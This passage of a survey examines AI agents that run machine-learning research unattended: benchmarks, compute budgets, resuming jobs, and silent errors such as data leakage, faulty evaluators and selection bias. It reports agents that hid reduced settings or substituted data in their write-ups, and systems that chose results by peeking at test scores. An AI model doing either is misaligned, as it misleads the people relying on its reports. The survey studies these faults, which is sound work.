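Recall@6 also doesn't measure one of the agent's most useful contributions, which was to increase the share of the catalogue that the system covered. The hand-tuned system covered only about 17%, because the other books had no record of being bought with anything else. During an experiment on something else, the Researcher noticed the gap and, without being asked, added a way to compute embeddings from a book's text alone, which raised coverage 5.8-fold. The agent could see the gap only because its instructions happened to include statistics about the data.

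### Check first or revert later?

The fast system has no Code Fixer. When an experiment fails, the harness restores the previous version and the agent tries something else. In one run, this happened in 4 of 21 iterations because the GPU ran out of memory. Reverting doesn't recover the time spent on the failed experiment, so the choice between reverting and using a Code Fixer depends on how much time a failure wastes.

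The average time that a check saves per iteration is

failure rate × share of failures caught × length of an iteration.

If 18% of iterations fail, as in the slow system, and the check catches two thirds of those failures (an illustrative figure), it saves 12% of the average iteration time. That is about 1.7 hours when an iteration takes 14 hours, but under 4 minutes when it takes 30 minutes. A check that takes five minutes to run would therefore save time only when iterations last longer than about 42 minutes.

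The cost difference is even larger because the slow system uses more GPUs. If a fast iteration costs $1, a slow one costs about $760, and the same check is worth 12 cents in the fast system and $91 in the slow one. Using a large model to rewrite a whole script can easily cost more than 12 cents.

This calculation assumes that a failed iteration runs for its full time. If failures typically come a quarter of the way through, the savings shrink to 25 minutes and less than one minute, and the five-minute check saves time only when iterations last nearly three hours or more. Checks therefore help most with faults that do not crash a run early, such as the one behind the job that ran for ten hours on one GPU. Chandran and colleagues also recommend preventing failures when iterations use a lot of resources and reverting when they use few, though they note that their rule is based on only two systems.

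Failures that each waste little time can still add up. The fast system's eleven timeouts took 110 minutes in total, so a loop that relies on reverting also needs a rule that stops it after several identical failures.

Another check is a short trial run, such as the 30 training steps in LinkedIn's single-GPU stage, which Ray and colleagues describe. The trial tests whether the error falls and the calculations stay stable, and it looks for suspicious signs such as nearly constant outputs. Of 115 attempts to generate and fully train a model, 92 succeeded, but LinkedIn has no comparison with attempts that skipped the trial. A trial on one GPU also cannot reveal a mistake in dividing work among several GPUs, or an evaluator that will time out on the full output. The Code Fixer can find such mistakes because it reads the code.

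### Resuming an interrupted job

When training takes days, the agent's session may end before the job does. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-RecSys*, describe a system for Meta's recommendation models that assumes neither the session nor its server will last. It keeps its records in shared storage that every server can reach:

- A registry lists the active ideas and which session is working on each.
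- Each idea has its own file with its current stage, code version, job numbers and results.
- A history records the outcome of every finished experiment. The system only ever adds lines to it, so one damaged entry cannot corrupt the others.
- A log records every action that each session took.
- Each model has a playbook, written in plain language, with working commands and settings as well as past errors and their fixes.

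Ordinary scripts update the registry, the idea files and the history, because one wrong entry could derail an experiment. A new session reads the registry, the idea's file and the previous session's log, checks whether the job has finished on the computing cluster, and continues from there. In one case, an agent had just finished a code change when it lost its server. Another agent, on a different server, noticed that its copy of the code lacked the change. It read the log, retrieved the draft change from the code-review system and completed the experiment without human help.

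Waiting for a training job to finish can also break an agent. Auto-RecSys used background agents to monitor training, but they failed after three to five hours because every status check added text until the context window overflowed. The system diagnosed the problem and replaced the agents with a scheduled task that starts each check with an empty context.

Other systems save their state in similar ways. *Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026) saves its experiment memory and the status of every running job to a database after each stage. At LinkedIn, production work can take GPUs away from an experiment at any time, but the agent keeps running and keeps its files and history while it waits for GPUs to become available again.

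Li and colleagues measured reliability over 31 iterations on one model by counting the steps the agent spent recovering from operational failures, such as wrong hardware settings or incompatible software packages. They excluded ordinary debugging of new code. The average fell from 4.0 steps per iteration at the start to 1.3 as the playbook grew. At iteration 21, the team switched to a new baseline model with different hardware and software requirements, and the next five iterations all needed repairs. In the last six iterations, the average was 0.5 steps, and five needed no repair.

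The playbook seems to have prevented the errors, since they returned when its contents went out of date and disappeared once it had new entries. But the test covered one model, with no comparison run without a playbook, and the final figure is based on six iterations.

Stored research findings can go out of date in the same way. In the ten-week image-recognition project, the agent found that mixup, a technique that blends pairs of training images, lowered accuracy by 0.68 percentage points. On a harder dataset with a larger model, mixup raised accuracy by 0.77 points. The agent rechecked its old settings only after a person prompted it. A permanent rule against mixup would have prevented a useful experiment, so each stored finding needs a record of the model and data on which it held.

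## How much compute time do the runs need, and what does more of it buy?

Published tests of unattended model development mostly last between 40 minutes and two days, and most of the improvement comes early. Extra hours help an agent that still has failed jobs to rerun or ideas to try. Many agents stop improving, or stop working, well before their time runs out.

*1GC-7RC* (Kampa, Deuser and colleagues, 2026) sets the shortest time limits, on seven small training tasks. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) allows ten hours, and *MLE-Bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) recommends 24. An AlphaLab campaign can take twice as long as that. All four seem short compared with Amazon's slow system, where a single iteration takes most of a day.

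| Setting | Hardware | Time | Work done in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1GC-7RC | One A100 GPU | 40 to 120 minutes | One small model, usually trained from scratch |
| PostTrainBench | One H100 GPU | Up to 10 hours | One small language model, tuned for one test |
| MLE-bench | One A10 GPU | 24 hours by default | One data-science competition |
| AlphaLab | Four H100 GPUs | 12 to 48 hours | Up to 50 experiments on one problem |
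| Amazon's slow system | Several GPUs | 9 to 19 hours | One iteration |

### Where the hours go

A run's length includes the time the agent spends reading, planning and writing code, and the time the GPUs spend training. It also includes waiting, for example when a job queues for a machine or a GPU sits idle until the agent responds.

Training can take up less than half of a run's time. In AlphaLab's pretraining task, each experiment trains for 20 minutes on one GPU, so fifty experiments need about 17 GPU-hours, or a little over four hours on four GPUs. Yet even the shortest AlphaLab campaign on any task took 12 hours. Much of the difference must have gone to exploring the data, writing and repairing code, analysing results and waiting. At Amazon, where each training job is so long, training probably takes up most of the time.

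An agent that misjudges training time can spend more than half its time budget on a job that cannot finish. Rank and colleagues describe a ten-hour run in which an agent on Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve a small model's programming. The agent started training on 203,178 examples. After five hours and 43 minutes, the job was 38% complete, with nine hours to go, and it timed out. The agent then cut the data to 20,000 examples, finished a shorter job and fixed a missing-file error. With 48 minutes left, it trained once more. The share of test problems the model solved rose from zero at the start to 37.3%.

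GPU time and model calls can cost similar amounts. Rank and colleagues assume an H100 costs $2.50 to $3 per hour, so a ten-hour run costs up to $30 and the benchmark's full set of 28 runs costs up to $840. Model calls, apparently for the same full set, cost from under $35 with some GPT-5 models to about $910 with Qwen3 Max. At the same GPU prices, an AlphaLab campaign would need about $120 to $580 of GPU time in addition to its $150 to $200 of model calls.

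### MLE-bench: medals in 24 hours

Kaggle is a website that hosts data-science competitions and awards medals to the leading entrants. MLE-bench gives agents 75 past Kaggle competitions and measures the percentage in which their predictions score well enough for any medal. Kaggle does not release the answers to its hidden tests, so Chan and colleagues split each public training set into new training and test data. The comparison with human entrants is therefore approximate, because the humans were scored on different test data.

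In October 2024, the best agent on the leaderboard won medals in 17.1% of the competitions. By February 2026, the top score was 77.8%, from Disarray, a system that combines four language models. Stronger models have come out since then.

The leaderboard's "known leakage" column has a tick for each agent whose developers have reported that it uses leaked test answers. Disarray has a tick, and so does LoongFlow, in second place with 62.7%. The best score without a tick is 61.3%. The column relies on disclosure, so an agent without a tick may still have used leaks.

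The benchmark's list of known problems includes four competitions whose files reveal answers. In one, the task is to predict which requests for free pizza will succeed, and a field containing the giver's username shows the outcome. Four of the 75 competitions can add at most 5.3 percentage points to a score. These leaks alone therefore cannot explain Disarray's 16-point lead over the best score without a tick, but the list may be incomplete.

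On the leaderboard, the agent PiEvolve won medals in 52.0% of competitions with 12 hours for each and in 61.3% with 24 hours, mostly by doing better on competitions of medium difficulty. MLEvolve, which uses the same main model, Gemini 3 Pro, also reached 61.3%, in 12 hours, so a better search method raised the score about as much as doubling the time did.

### PostTrainBench: ten hours to train an assistant

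A base language model has learned only to continue text. Post-training teaches it to follow instructions and answer questions. In PostTrainBench, an agent receives one of four base models and one of seven tests. Each model has at most about four billion parameters, and the tests cover subjects from competition mathematics to health advice. The agent has internet access but no starter code or training data. An AI judge checks each run for forbidden methods, such as training on the test questions, and any run that used them gets the untrained model's score.

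For each test, Rank and colleagues average the scores across the four models. They then combine the seven averages, giving each test a weight proportional to

1 / (official score − base score).

The official score comes from the version post-trained by the model's developer. That post-training raised the score in competition mathematics by 27.5 points and in function calling (writing correct requests to software tools) by 83.5 points, so a point in mathematics counts about three times as much as a point in function calling.

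*TrainExplorer* (2026) presents a newer system and compares it with more recent agents under the same ten-hour limit:

| Model or agent | Published | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | March 2026 | 7.5% |
| Base models with worked examples in the prompt | March 2026 | 18.1% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 23.2% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | November 2026 | 32.9% |
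| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | November 2026 | 36.2% |
| TrainExplorer with GLM-5.2 | November 2026 | 39.0% |
| Official post-trained models | March 2026 | 51.1% |

These averages are broadly comparable because they use the same base models, tests and weights. For two agents that appear in both publications, the averages differ by 1.2 points or less from one publication to the other. TrainExplorer's separate average of 37.8% does not belong in this table because it covers only one base model. The comparison has no results for GPT-6 or Claude Fable, so the best current agents may score higher.

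TrainExplorer's 39.0% may be slightly too high, because the system chooses its final model using the same questions that determine the reported score. It keeps whichever model had the best evaluation score during the search. Its developers then test that model three more times and report the mean, which reduces the noise in the final measurement but doesn't change how the model was chosen. Other agents' scores may have the same problem, since PostTrainBench lets every agent run the evaluation while it works.

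Epoch AI's *PostTrainBench* page describes the average as a measure of "broad post-training competence". The average covers a range of tasks, but each of the 28 runs only has to produce a model that specialises in one of them. This explains how agents can beat the official models on single tests. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, averaged 94% on function calling, compared with 85% for the official models, which also have to chat, reason and write.

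The time limit did not change between March and November, so the rise from 23.2% to 36.2% came from better agents. The harness also made a difference. Claude Code scored 31.7% with GLM-5.2, about seven points less than TrainExplorer with the same language model.

### Where the curves flatten

Rank and colleagues also varied the time limit. After one hour, agents had raised the average from 7.5% to between 10% and 12%. Claude Opus 4.5's results stopped improving after about five hours, while GPT-5.1 Codex Max's kept improving up to the ten-hour limit.

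Early gains are easier partly because base models often give correct answers in the wrong format. Putting worked examples in the prompt raises the average to 18.1% without any training. Rank and colleagues expect agents to reach about 30% fairly easily by teaching models to use the right format and follow instructions. Scoring much higher probably requires harder methods, such as training on a stronger model's outputs.

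AlphaLab's campaigns similarly improved quickly over the first 15 experiments, and by experiment 25 to 30 of 50 the best result was typically within 5% of its final value. Hogan and colleagues estimate that most campaigns could have stopped at around experiment 35 to 40.

The best score would level off in this way even if the agent learned nothing from earlier experiments. If each experiment's score were an independent draw from the same normal distribution, the best of 25 would average 1.97 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 50 would average 2.25. The second 25 experiments would add about an eighth of the total gain.

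Whether the last 5% matters depends on the task. On the autoresearch task, 24 hours of work by Claude Opus 4.6 improved the score by only 1.4% in total. But a 5% difference can also be due to chance. Hogan and colleagues ran GPT-5.2's pretraining experiments five times from identical starting material, and the best scores ranged from 0.964 to 1.020 bits per byte, a difference of nearly 6%. Someone who has enough compute for 100 experiments may therefore do better by splitting them into two separate campaigns than by running one long one.

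The same study compares AlphaLab with two cheaper ways of using GPT-5.2. Lower scores are better on both tasks:

| Method | Cost of model calls | Pretraining, bits per byte | Traffic forecasting error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request, with one retry | Under $1 | 1.248 | 0.0269 |
| Simple loop, 50 iterations | About $50 | 1.020 | 0.0278 |
| AlphaLab, up to 50 experiments | About $150 to $180 | 0.970 | 0.0220 |

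On traffic forecasting, the simple loop did slightly worse than the single request, which happened to produce a better first design. The loop could only revise its own. Most of these results come from single campaigns, so small differences mean little. On pretraining, moving from the simple loop to AlphaLab improved GPT-5.2's score by 0.050. Replacing GPT-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.6 within AlphaLab improved the score by another 0.212, to 0.758, for about $200.

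Human researchers once gained more from extra time than agents did. In *RE-Bench* (2024), Wijk, Lin and colleagues gave human experts and agents the same seven research-engineering tasks. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agent. Those agents ran on models from 2024, so the eight-hour crossover is out of date. But Claude Opus 4.5's plateau shows that later agents could still run out of useful ideas within a working day.

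A different search method may delay the plateau. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition with 30 questions, Claude Code stopped improving after five hours, while *TrainExplorer* rose from four correct answers (13.3%) to ten (33.3%) between the fifth hour and the tenth. Each score is the best reached so far, so luck may have contributed to the rise.

TrainExplorer also changed its training objective or data source between 37.5% of consecutive training runs, compared with 9.5% for Claude Code. It draws up a list of possible strategies from a library of more than 300 research papers, then changes one component at a time. In tests on one base model, removing the planning stage lowered the score by 5.3 points, and allowing several changes at once lowered it by 3.6. Extra hours seem to help more when the agent has something different to try.

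### Unused time

Many agents stop before their time limit. In PostTrainBench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex typically stopped within two or three hours. Rank and colleagues tried a 20-hour limit but abandoned it because agents often stopped before the tenth hour. Within each harness, longer runs tended to score higher. This may be partly because agents with better ideas have more reason to continue, so forcing an agent to run longer might not help.

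More reasoning effort does not reliably improve scores either. High effort raised GPT-5.3 Codex's score from 13.8% to 17.8% but nearly doubled the time it took. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% at medium effort and 17.2% at high. Rank and colleagues suspect that its longer reasoning filled the context window and forced more compaction, although a difference this small could also be chance.

Time management matters more when the limit is short. In 1GC-7RC, a watchdog program stops the agent when its time is up, and the harness then looks for the best saved model. An agent that saves its models regularly can work until the time limit without losing everything. Kampa and colleagues ran seven agents five times on each of the seven tasks, for a total of 245 runs, and recorded how much of the time each agent used.

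Six of the agents typically used all of their allotted time. Codex with GPT-5.5 used 50.15% of its time on average, but it had the best mean score on three of the seven tasks. On some tasks, it trained several small models early, combined their predictions and stopped once the combination scored well. Kampa and colleagues think it stopped to save on model usage. Their results do not show how much its scores would have improved if it had used the rest of its time.

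More attempts did not mean better results. Qwen 3.6 Plus often launched 20 to 30 training scripts per run on the heaviest tasks, but it had the lowest overall score, an average improvement of 18.8% over the supplied starting scripts. Claude Opus 4.7 typically launched five to eight and had the highest score, 30.2%. In one run, Qwen's 36 scripts all used the same basic network with different settings, whereas Opus compared several designs. Opus is probably also the stronger model, so launching fewer scripts would not by itself have improved Qwen's results.

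### What extra hours can and cannot repair

More compute time can help when an agent has made too few attempts. The harness can rerun jobs that failed because of a broken machine or a coding error, and the agent can test settings it had not yet tried. With a larger budget, AlphaLab could have rerun the eight experiments it lost to an indentation error.

Faster hardware did not help when the agent planned too little. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues had Codex with GPT-5.4 write three research papers in each of eight fields that need GPUs. They then repeated the work with a matching budget on H100s, which are much faster than the workstation GPU used in the first round. AI reviewers that could inspect the code and logs gave the first set an average of 4.51 out of 10 and the second 4.26. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the agent's experiment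 design, not compute, was the bottleneck.

That conclusion is reasonable for this agent but may not apply to others. The fall of 0.25 points is small. Across all the fields in the study, Codex planned an average of only 5.7 experiments per paper, and 41% of its papers had too little evidence, such as a single small dataset. An agent that plans so few experiments has little use for a faster GPU. Claude Code planned 10.6 experiments and worked for 13.0 hours in total, compared with 6.8 for Codex, and 26% of its papers had too little evidence. Kimi Code planned the most experiments, 13.2, but worked for only 4.1 hours, and 82% of its papers had too little evidence. More time might have helped Kimi Code, but only if it had used the time to run its planned experiments.

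A longer run also doesn't correct a bad choice of question or evidence. The agent that Kirgis and colleagues tested had six days per project and still relied on weak evidence. In AlphaLab's traffic campaign, Claude Opus 4.6 settled on one type of network after about ten experiments and never tried the type that worked best for GPT-5.2. It used 14 of its 50 experiments to adjust finished forecasts, with no meaningful gain. It eventually noted that the remaining errors were almost random, which left nothing for such adjustments to correct.

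A wrong metric can waste all of a run's compute time. GPT-5.1-mini ran 33 AlphaLab pretraining experiments with a faulty conversion to bits per byte, which produced scores from zero to infinity. It identified the fault in its notes only after it had used up its budget. More time would have let it start again, but the 33 results would still have been unusable. An infinite score is obviously wrong, but if the conversion had produced believable numbers, the agent could have kept improving them until its budget ran out.

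## Which errors leave no error message?

The repair cycle depends on an error message, and a silent error produces none. The loop still compares the faulty program's score with the current best program's. If the error makes the score look better, the loop keeps the faulty program and builds on it.

In ordinary software, agents make many errors that produce no error message. *RepoZero* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, May 2026) is a benchmark that tests whether agents can rebuild existing programs in another programming language. A rebuilt program passed only if its output exactly matched the original's on hidden tests. Among the open models, failures rarely came from runtime errors, but about 40% of the code that ran gave the wrong output. Exact matching is strict, so some of these mismatches may have been trivial. The best model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6, passed 55% of the tasks that started from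 Python and 48% of those that started from C or C++. Stronger models have come out since.

On the same benchmark, a second agent made silent errors visible by writing new test inputs, running the original program to get the right answers, and sending any mismatches back to the first agent as error messages. Two rounds of this raised one model's pass rate from 26% to 43%. The method needs a program that already gives the right answers, which model development rarely has, because nobody knows in advance what score a new design should get.

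Silent errors can enter at four places, and they affect the score differently:

| Place | Example | Usual effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Test records also appear in the training data | Too high |
| Training code | A formula in the training procedure is wrong | Too low, or no visible change |
| Evaluator | A unit conversion is wrong | Too high or too low |
| Interpretation | The agent treats a result from a few cases as proof | None, but the conclusion is wrong |

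### Data leakage

*Model validation in machine learning* (2026) defines data leakage as the use of information during model development that would not be available at the time of a real prediction. The simplest case is a record that appears in both the training and test data.

Suppose a model correctly diagnoses 80% of patients it has never seen. The test set has 100 patients, but 20 of them are also in the training data, and the model has memorised their diagnoses. It gets those 20 right, plus 80% of the other 80, which is 64. The reported accuracy is 84%, although the model is no better at diagnosing new patients. In general, if the true accuracy is *a* and the model has memorised a fraction *f* of the test set, the reported accuracy is

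*a* + *f* × (1 − *a*).

The error grows in proportion to *f*. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) reports a nearly linear rise for models trained to detect security flaws in code when between 20% and 100% of the test set was added to the training data.

In *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, Sharma (2026) measured how five common mistakes affected the scores of three types of model on eight datasets. Each comparison used the same data, model and split, with and without the mistake. The score was the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 50%.

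| Mistake | Average change in AUC, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Replacing categories with average outcomes before splitting the data | +2.42 |
| Choosing the most predictive columns before splitting | +1.93 |
| Copying 20% of the test records into the training data | +1.52 |
| Rescaling the columns before splitting | −0.01 |
| Filling in missing values before splitting | −0.11 |

The first mistake in the table involves target encoding, which replaces a category, such as a postcode, with the average outcome for that category. Suppose a postcode has five customers, four in the training data and one in the test data. Two of the four training customers cancelled their subscriptions, so the correct code is 2/4, or 0.5. If the agent computes the average before splitting the data, the average includes the test customer's outcome. The code is then 3/5 (0.6) if that customer cancelled and 2/5 (0.4)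 if not, so it depends on the outcome the model is meant to predict.

Sharma used a random category unrelated to the outcome, so any consistent gain had to come from the leak. With logistic regression, a simple statistical model, the gain was 5.87 points when each category had about two records. It was only 0.61 points when each category had fifty, because a single record has little effect on the average of that many.

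Rescaling and filling in missing values made almost no difference because these steps don't use the outcomes. They still break the separation between training and test data, and Sharma notes that such steps can bias results under other conditions. A leak's effect on the score also depends on the model. Copied test records raised the score by 2.55 points for random forests, which can memorise individual records, and by 0.65 for logistic regression.

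Near-copies cause the same problem and are harder to find. Developers often enlarge a dataset by adding altered copies, such as rotated photographs. If they split the data afterwards, a photograph can end up in the training set and its rotated copy in the test set. *Model validation in machine learning* recommends removing duplicates, then keeping each original and its copies on the same side of the split.

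Forecasting code can mistakenly use information from after the time of the forecast, an error called leakage. When AlphaLab built its evaluator for exchange-rate forecasts, it calculated one input, recent volatility, using the current day's closing price, which nobody would know when making the forecast. The Critic, a separate agent that reviewed the code, caught the mistake before the experiments began. In the electricity campaign, however, Hogan and colleagues found several implausibly low errors and suspected leakage in how the agents had prepared the data. AlphaLab had flagged these results in its progress reports but did not exclude them automatically.

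People make these mistakes too. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) cites a survey by Kapoor and Narayanan that lists 294 papers with documented leakage in 17 fields. The survey also found that published code rarely prepares the data separately within each split, which is a well-known remedy. Language models learn to program partly from published code, so they may omit this step too.

### Faults in the training code

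A mistake in the training procedure can leave every usual measurement looking normal. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes one in GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method for language models. The code miscalculated a ratio in the term that limits how far the model drifts from an earlier version. The training error still fell, the reward rose and the benchmark score stayed stable. To find the fault, someone had to compare the code with the published formula or check the ratio for individual words. An agent that reads only the error, the reward and the benchmark score would have no reason to do either.

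Repairing a runtime error can also create a silent one. In *Beyond Execution* (2026), agents tried to reproduce published experiments. In 6 of 30 runs, they reduced settings such as the batch size or the number of training epochs to fit the available resources and did not mention the change in their final reports. A reader would wrongly blame the original method for any resulting drop in performance.

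*BuggyMLE* (Wu, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents find and repair faults in machine-learning code. An agent planted bugs in 22 working projects, in places ranging from data loading to evaluation. Other agents then had to repair the projects without a description of the bugs or a clean copy of the code. In one example project, the program still produced a score after each added bug, but the score kept falling. The first bug alone lowered it below the median human entry in the original competition. Other planted bugs may have caused crashes, so the benchmark may not measure only silent errors.

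With one bug per project, the best model repaired 95% of the projects. In the hardest version, with about 50 bugs per project, the best result was 9%. This drop could occur even if agents fix each bug just as reliably. If an agent has a 95% chance of fixing any one bug, independently of the others, its chance of fixing all 50 is 0.95^50, or about 8%. A long run that adds code at every iteration can therefore end with a faulty program even if the agent catches nearly every mistake.

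### Faults in the evaluator

An evaluator fault can damage every experiment in a run, because every candidate gets its score from the same code. The bits-per-byte score used in pretraining is a good example. Training code usually measures a model's error in nats per token. A token is a short piece of text, and a nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.443 bits. The conversion is

bits per byte = nats per token × 1.443 ÷ bytes per token.

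GPT-5.1-mini's faulty conversion in AlphaLab produced obviously absurd scores, but a similar mistake could easily produce a believable one. If a model has an error of 3.0 nats per token and its tokens average 5.38 bytes, as they did in AlphaLab's best pretrained model, the correct score is 0.80 bits per byte. Leaving out the factor of 1.443 that converts nats to bits gives 0.56, which would appear to beat AlphaLab's actual best of 0.758 by a wide margin.

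That mistake lowers all scores by the same proportion, so it wouldn't change the ranking, but a fixed value for bytes per token would. If the agent switches to shorter tokens, averaging 4 bytes, each token is easier to predict and the error falls to 2.3 nats per token. The true score is 0.83, slightly worse than before. An evaluator that still divides by 5.38 bytes per token reports 0.62, so the loop keeps the worse model.

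AlphaLab's rankings did go wrong during GPT-5.2's pretraining campaign, for a different reason. Before a full 20-minute experiment, the system runs a short trial to check that the code works. The leaderboard mixed scores from these trials, about 8.0 bits per byte, with scores from full experiments, about 0.98 to 1.21. GPT-5.2's models predicted text one byte at a time. A byte has 256 possible values, so random guessing scores exactly 8 bits per byte (2^8 = 256), which means the models in the trials had learned almost nothing. A good design with only a trial score therefore ranked below a poor design that had trained fully.

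The agent that plans the experiments noticed the problem and wrote a warning in its notes. A score of 8.0 is easy to spot among scores near 1. In traffic forecasting, some scores came from trials on 10 test cases instead of 6,034, and those could more easily pass for real results.

In AlphaLab's task of writing fast GPU programs, the evaluator checks that a new program gives the same output as a trusted one. The first version of this check used the new program's output as the reference, which made it far too lenient. The search could have selected programs that were fast because they skipped part of the calculation, but the Critic also found this mistake before the experiments started.

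### Wrong conclusions from correct scores

Sometimes the data, the code and the score are all correct, but the conclusion is still wrong. AlphaLab's best exchange-rate model had a Sharpe ratio (average return divided by its variability) of 4.21, compared with about 0.16 for a simple baseline. But the test contained only five trades in each of eight currencies, and AlphaLab rightly warned in its own analysis that the result was not reliable evidence.

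The agent that Kirgis and colleagues tested was less careful with its weak evidence. An agent may also write up a study that differs from the one it planned. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang and colleagues found that the completed experiments did not match the planned ones in 18% of Claude Code's papers, 21% of Codex's and 33% of Kimi Code's. A reader who sees only the final score cannot tell that part of the plan is missing.

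### Four pitfalls in automated research

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (September 2025), Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah tested two open-source systems for errors that leave no error message. The systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, take a project from an idea to a finished paper. The researchers used a new task so that the language models could not have memorised it. Each example was a row of coloured shapes, and a model had to learn a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting it.

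In the first test, each system had to choose four of 20 benchmark datasets, which had random names and appeared in a new order each time. The list also gave the best previous score on each dataset, which was higher for the easier ones. Agent Laboratory took the first four datasets on the list, regardless of difficulty, in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice. The AI Scientist v2 preferred easy datasets when it could see the previous scores. The easiest fifth made up 47% of its choices in that case, compared with 18% when the scores were hidden.

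To detect data leakage, the researchers reversed 20% or 30% of the test labels at random. A model that has learned the rule perfectly then scores about 80% or 70%, and a much higher score suggests that it has seen the test labels. Neither The AI Scientist v2 nor Agent Laboratory trained on the test data in 20 runs each. But The AI Scientist v2 scored above the expected maximum in five runs and reached 100% in three of them. It had replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or with data it had made up, and its papers did not always say so. Agent Laboratory also replaced the data in two runs and did not disclose it in either paper.

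To test for misuse of metrics, Luo and colleagues defined two equally valid versions of accuracy, one giving more weight to rows with many different shapes and the other to rows with many colours. They added wrong labels that lowered one score more than the other. A system that chose metrics to make its results look better would report only the higher score. Agent Laboratory instead followed the order of the instructions. When the shape metric came first, it reported only that metric in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it was the lower score. The AI Scientist v2 reported neither metric in 16 of 40 runs and used others, such as its training error. Luo and colleagues found no sign of deliberate misuse, but readers still would not get the measurement the user had asked for.

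The last test produced the clearest evidence of a fault. Both systems use a language model to decide which of several experiments to develop or report, and this model has access to the test scores. The researchers took five experiments whose rankings agreed on training, validation and test data. They then reversed the test scores, so that the experiment with the best training and validation results had the worst test result. A system that chose correctly would make the same choice after this change.

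| System | Chose the best on validation, before and after the reversal | Chose the worst on validation, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | 78.5%, then 43.5% | 1%, then 10% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 82%, then 31.5% | 0%, then 49% |

Both systems were therefore using the test data to choose their results, so the data no longer provided an independent check. Their designers had allowed this by showing the test scores to the model that made the choice. Designers can prevent this by hiding the scores until the choice is final.

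These results cover two systems that used language models from 2025 or earlier, and newer agents may choose benchmarks and metrics more sensibly. But a better model might not correct the selection fault, because the system would still show it the test scores.

### Finding the faults afterwards

Luo and colleagues also tested whether a language model reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could detect the four pitfalls. For each pitfall, it judged 200 projects, half of which had that pitfall, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. It saw either the finished paper alone or the paper with the full logs and code.

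| Pitfall | Correct with the paper alone | Correct with paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Poor choice of benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misuse of metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Choosing results after seeing them | 53.5% | 70.0% |

With only the paper, the reviewer did about as well as guessing: it found 47% of the leaks and wrongly flagged 56% of the clean projects. With the logs and code, it found 83% and wrongly flagged 22%. The researchers had planted the leaks, since neither system had leaked test data on its own, by adding the test set to the training set and changing the logs to match. Such leaks are obvious, and a reviewer would probably find a faulty target encoding less often.

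More recent work has looked for faults that agents introduced themselves. *Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined projects from AutoSOTA, a system whose agents try to improve on published machine-learning results. Of its 188 public projects, 96 had enough code and data to check, and 28 of these (29%) had at least one mismatch between the report and the code. In ten, the method in the code differed substantially from the description, and seven had data leakage. The rate may be different in the other 92 projects.

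Rerunning the code did not reliably expose these faults. The reported scores were reproducible in 33 projects, but eight of those still had a mismatch. A rerun repeats any mistake in the code, so it can confirm that the program produced a number but not what the number means.

Leaks are also uncommon enough to make false alarms a problem. If the reviewer from the four-pitfalls study had checked these 96 projects with the same error rates, it would have found about six of the seven leaks and wrongly flagged about 20 other projects. Shen and colleagues tested an adapted version of that reviewer, running on GPT-5.4, on the broader task of finding any mismatch. It flagged all 28 faulty projects but also 66 of the 68 projects without a fault, so it was right about only 31% of the 96.

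## Why can a loop that keeps the best result report false progress?

A loop that keeps the highest-scoring candidate can report false progress even when its data, code and evaluator are all correct. Every score depends partly on chance, so the loop tends to keep lucky candidates as well as good ones.

### The luck of the winner

Suppose an agent tries 50 changes that do nothing. Their scores still differ, because training depends on a random seed and the validation data is only a sample. By the earlier calculation for normally distributed scores, the best of the 50 will on average be 2.25 standard deviations above its true value, compared with 1.54 for 10 changes and 3.24 for 1,000. The log would also show three or four improvements, because in a series of 50 random scores, a later score beats the previous best about that many times.

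For a classifier that is right 80% of the time, accuracy measured on 5,000 validation examples has a standard deviation of 0.57 percentage points. If 50 equally good classifiers made unrelated mistakes, the highest-scoring one would look about 1.3 points better than it is, on average. Candidates from one run tend to get the same examples wrong, so the effect is usually smaller.

Statisticians call this selection bias, or the winner's curse. Any single score is as likely to be too low as too high. The bias appears when the loop picks a candidate because its score is high. If the candidates' true quality has variance *q*² and the noise has variance *n*², the share of the winner's lead over the average candidate that is real is, on average,

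*q*² / (*q*² + *n*²).

When the real differences and the noise have equal variance, half of the lead is luck. Late in a run, the agent has usually found the easy improvements, so the real differences are smaller. If their standard deviation falls to a third of the noise's, nine tenths of the lead is luck.

Training again with a new seed shows whether a change scored well only because of a lucky seed. Checking whether a candidate just happens to suit the validation file requires new data, because the second run is scored on the same examples.

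### Using the same validation data repeatedly

The problem gets worse when each result influences the next experiment. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains that a score on held-out data is a fair estimate only if the model does not depend on that data. An agent that uses a validation score to decide what to try next makes its later models depend on the validation data, even if it never trains on it.

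*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) uses a deliberate attack on a competition leaderboard to show how far selection can inflate a score. The attacker submits random answers to a set of yes-or-no questions, keeps the submissions that score at least 50%, and then submits their majority vote. The kept submissions are right slightly more often than chance on the leaderboard's questions, and the vote combines these slight advantages into a higher score, even though the answers were random.

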